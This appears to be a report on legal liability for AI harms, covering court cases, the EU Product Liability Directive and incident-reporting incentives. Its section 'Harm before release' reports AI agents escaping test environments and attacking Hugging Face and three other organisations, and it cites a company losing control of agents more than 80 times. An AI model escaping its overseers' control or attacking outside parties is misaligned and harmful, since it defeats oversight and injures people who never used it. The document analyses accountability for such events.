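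*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, a study of 903 medical devices, found that those without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Devices with missing information on clinical studies were also more likely to be recalled. Devices with problems of incorrect use had an estimated recall rate about three times as high, but the uncertainty range for that ratio was 0.97 to 10.71, so there may be no real difference.

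Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices in the larger study but had 92 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. The companies' devices may instead be in more hospitals, where more people can find the faults. The study cannot separate the two explanations.

These findings do not give a failure rate for hosted AI. The study leaves out software updates that the maker did not label as recalls, which are the closest equivalent to rolling back a hosted model. But a recall leaves a public record of its cause and status. Model companies have no general duty to publish one when they correct a hosted model, so nobody can calculate comparable figures for them.

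### Where courts have placed responsibility

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said he could buy a normal ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

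In February 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling clearly holds the deployer responsible, but it comes from a small-claims body whose decisions do not bind other courts. The tribunal also heard almost nothing about how the chatbot worked, and did not consider whether a supplier should share the cost.

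In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued the vendor of a hiring tool rather than the employers who used it. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says employers rejected him for more than 100 jobs after he applied through Workday's software. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed much of Mobley's case against Workday to proceed. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had handed its software the task of rejecting candidates. She rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday had told the court that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the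 relevant period.

In these rulings, the courts decided who could sue whom, but not whether the software discriminated or how far responsibility extends up the supply chain. Even if the software firm in the hiring case were the employer's agent, the model company might still argue that it had only supplied a general tool.

A model company can also blame the user for harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave him explicit instructions, according to the Washington Examiner's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. In its response that November, OpenAI denied causing the death and attributed it at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT. It cited terms that bar under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid users to bypass its safeguards, and said the chatbot had urged him to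 seek help more than 100 times.

That response is a defence, not a ruling, so it does not establish that breaking the terms of use relieves a provider of liability. The argument seems weakest where the provider could foresee and detect the misuse. OpenAI knew that teenagers used its chatbot, and the conversations passed through its own servers. A software firm has a stronger argument against an employer that disguises its nursing vacancies.

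American states have begun to sue as well. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings about ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). According to PPC Land (2026), the grounds include negligence and strict liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. At least eight states had brought such cases by November 2026.

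### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Strict liability will cover software throughout the EU under the new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985 and applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt.

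An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that anybody was careless. For AI, the directive changes several things:

- **Updates.** Under the old rules, a maker could often escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist when it sold the product. That defence is no longer available if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, while the maker still controls the software.
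- **Components.** The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole product. A hosted model would probably count as a component, so a patient injured by a diagnostic tool could also sue the model company.
- **Evidence.** A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
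- **Complexity.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

Companies cannot use a contract to exclude this liability towards an injured person. They can still divide the cost among themselves, and a small software maker can agree with its business customer that the customer will not pass the cost on to the software maker.

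The directive takes effect through national laws, which EU countries must pass by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet, for example, approved a bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there normally cannot rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

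The directive, however, does very little for the rejected applicant. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, such as a missed salary, on their own. She could claim if the rejection caused a medically recognised illness, but she would have to prove that the tool was defective and had caused the illness.

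A separate AI Liability Directive might have helped her more. The Commission proposed it in 2022 to make it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk systems and to link fault to an AI system's output, including in discrimination cases. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew the proposal that October.

### What a rejected applicant can still claim

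The applicant's best route in the EU is ordinary discrimination law. If she can establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. Interview rates for people with and without career breaks might be enough, but she would have to get them from the employer.

The EU Court of Justice considered this difficulty in 2012, in a case brought by Galina Meister, whom a German company had twice turned down for a software job. The court ruled that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired somebody else, or on what grounds. But it also said that an employer's refusal to disclose any information can help establish a presumption of discrimination. An employer that says its supplier will not explain how the score works might therefore weaken its own case.

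She can also claim under data protection law if somebody processed her data unlawfully and she can prove that this harmed her. Her loss is hard to value in either case. If 200 people applied for one job, a fair score would have improved her chance of getting it but not guaranteed it. Courts may award a modest sum for the discrimination, but few people would sue on their own for that amount. Group claims such as Mobley's make such cases more worthwhile, and an equality body that learns of an Article 73 report could help identify the group.

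### Harm before release

Most of these rules assume someone has put a product on the market. In July 2026, agents running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not sold those versions to anyone, and Hugging Face was not using them.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November under state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, without the safeguards it gives released models, and missed signs that agents had already escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it.

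The state wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged practices. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, and that OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet decided whether risky testing can be a public nuisance. If it can, a model company would owe care to people who were never its customers, even before it releases anything.

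The EU is examining the same attack, along with incidents in which Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission's AI Office had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked about security, outside evaluation and how model use is monitored.

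Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. Fines could reach 3 per cent of annual turnover. The European Parliament and Council have also allowed the AI Office to charge up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day that a breach continues.

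*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies at all. The text published by Osborne Clarke exempts models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", and another clause excludes testing before release. The Commission could answer that a company preparing a commercial model has more than a scientific purpose, and that the company's duty to assess systemic risk includes risks that arise during development. A broad reading of the exemption would leave a serious gap, because companies may test their most capable models with fewer safeguards than their customers get.

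### Does liability improve monitoring?

The usual argument for liability is that companies will spend money to prevent harm they would have to pay for. The hiring example shows that this depends heavily on people finding out about the harm. If the tool's error rate rises from 5 to 8 per cent, a firm that reviews 400 cases a week will typically notice after about 300 extra misjudgements, while a firm that reviews 40 will typically notice after about 3,000.

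The larger programme therefore spares about 2,700 people each time such a fault occurs, and costs roughly €37,000 a year more. Suppose there is one such fault every five years, and 1 per cent of those affected win €2,000 each. The firm saves:

2,700 × 0.01 × €2,000 ÷ 5 = €10,800 a year

On financial grounds alone, the firm should choose the smaller programme and let the fault run for half a year. The extra reviews would pay for themselves only if about 3.5 per cent of the people affected won their claims, and fewer may do so because a rejected applicant can seldom tell that anything went wrong. Liability works better for injuries that people notice, such as a wrong dose of medicine.

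Liability can also make companies wary of keeping records. A weekly report that career-break scores have fallen helps the engineer who has to fix the tool, but it is just as useful to a claimant's lawyer. Florida's case against OpenAI refers to internal safety warnings, and a cautious company lawyer might respond by advising staff to write fewer of them. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all known incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

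Yet NTIA's *Using Accountability Inputs* (2024) describes records and evaluations as necessary for courts, regulators and buyers to hold companies to account. If companies stop keeping them, liability becomes much less effective. The law can discourage this by making a missing record a greater legal risk to the company than a damaging one, and the Product Liability Directive's presumption of a defect partly does so. But the presumption does not cover discrimination, and a company that never measures bias still has little to disclose in such cases.

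Experience in hospitals suggests that being open about errors need not be ruinous. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began to tell patients about medical errors and offer compensation where it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues found in 2010 that new claims had fallen from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.75. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not have caused the whole decline.

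Aviation keeps some reporting separate from punishment. American pilots who report an unintentional mistake to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, though not if there was an accident or a crime. California's SB 53 adopts some of this confidentiality by exempting AI incident reports from public records requests.

A similar rule for AI could protect reports of early warnings and near misses while still letting courts obtain the underlying logs. An engineer could then report a suspicious fall in scores without giving claimants an admission of fault, and a woman rejected because of that fall could still obtain the scores she needs to prove it.
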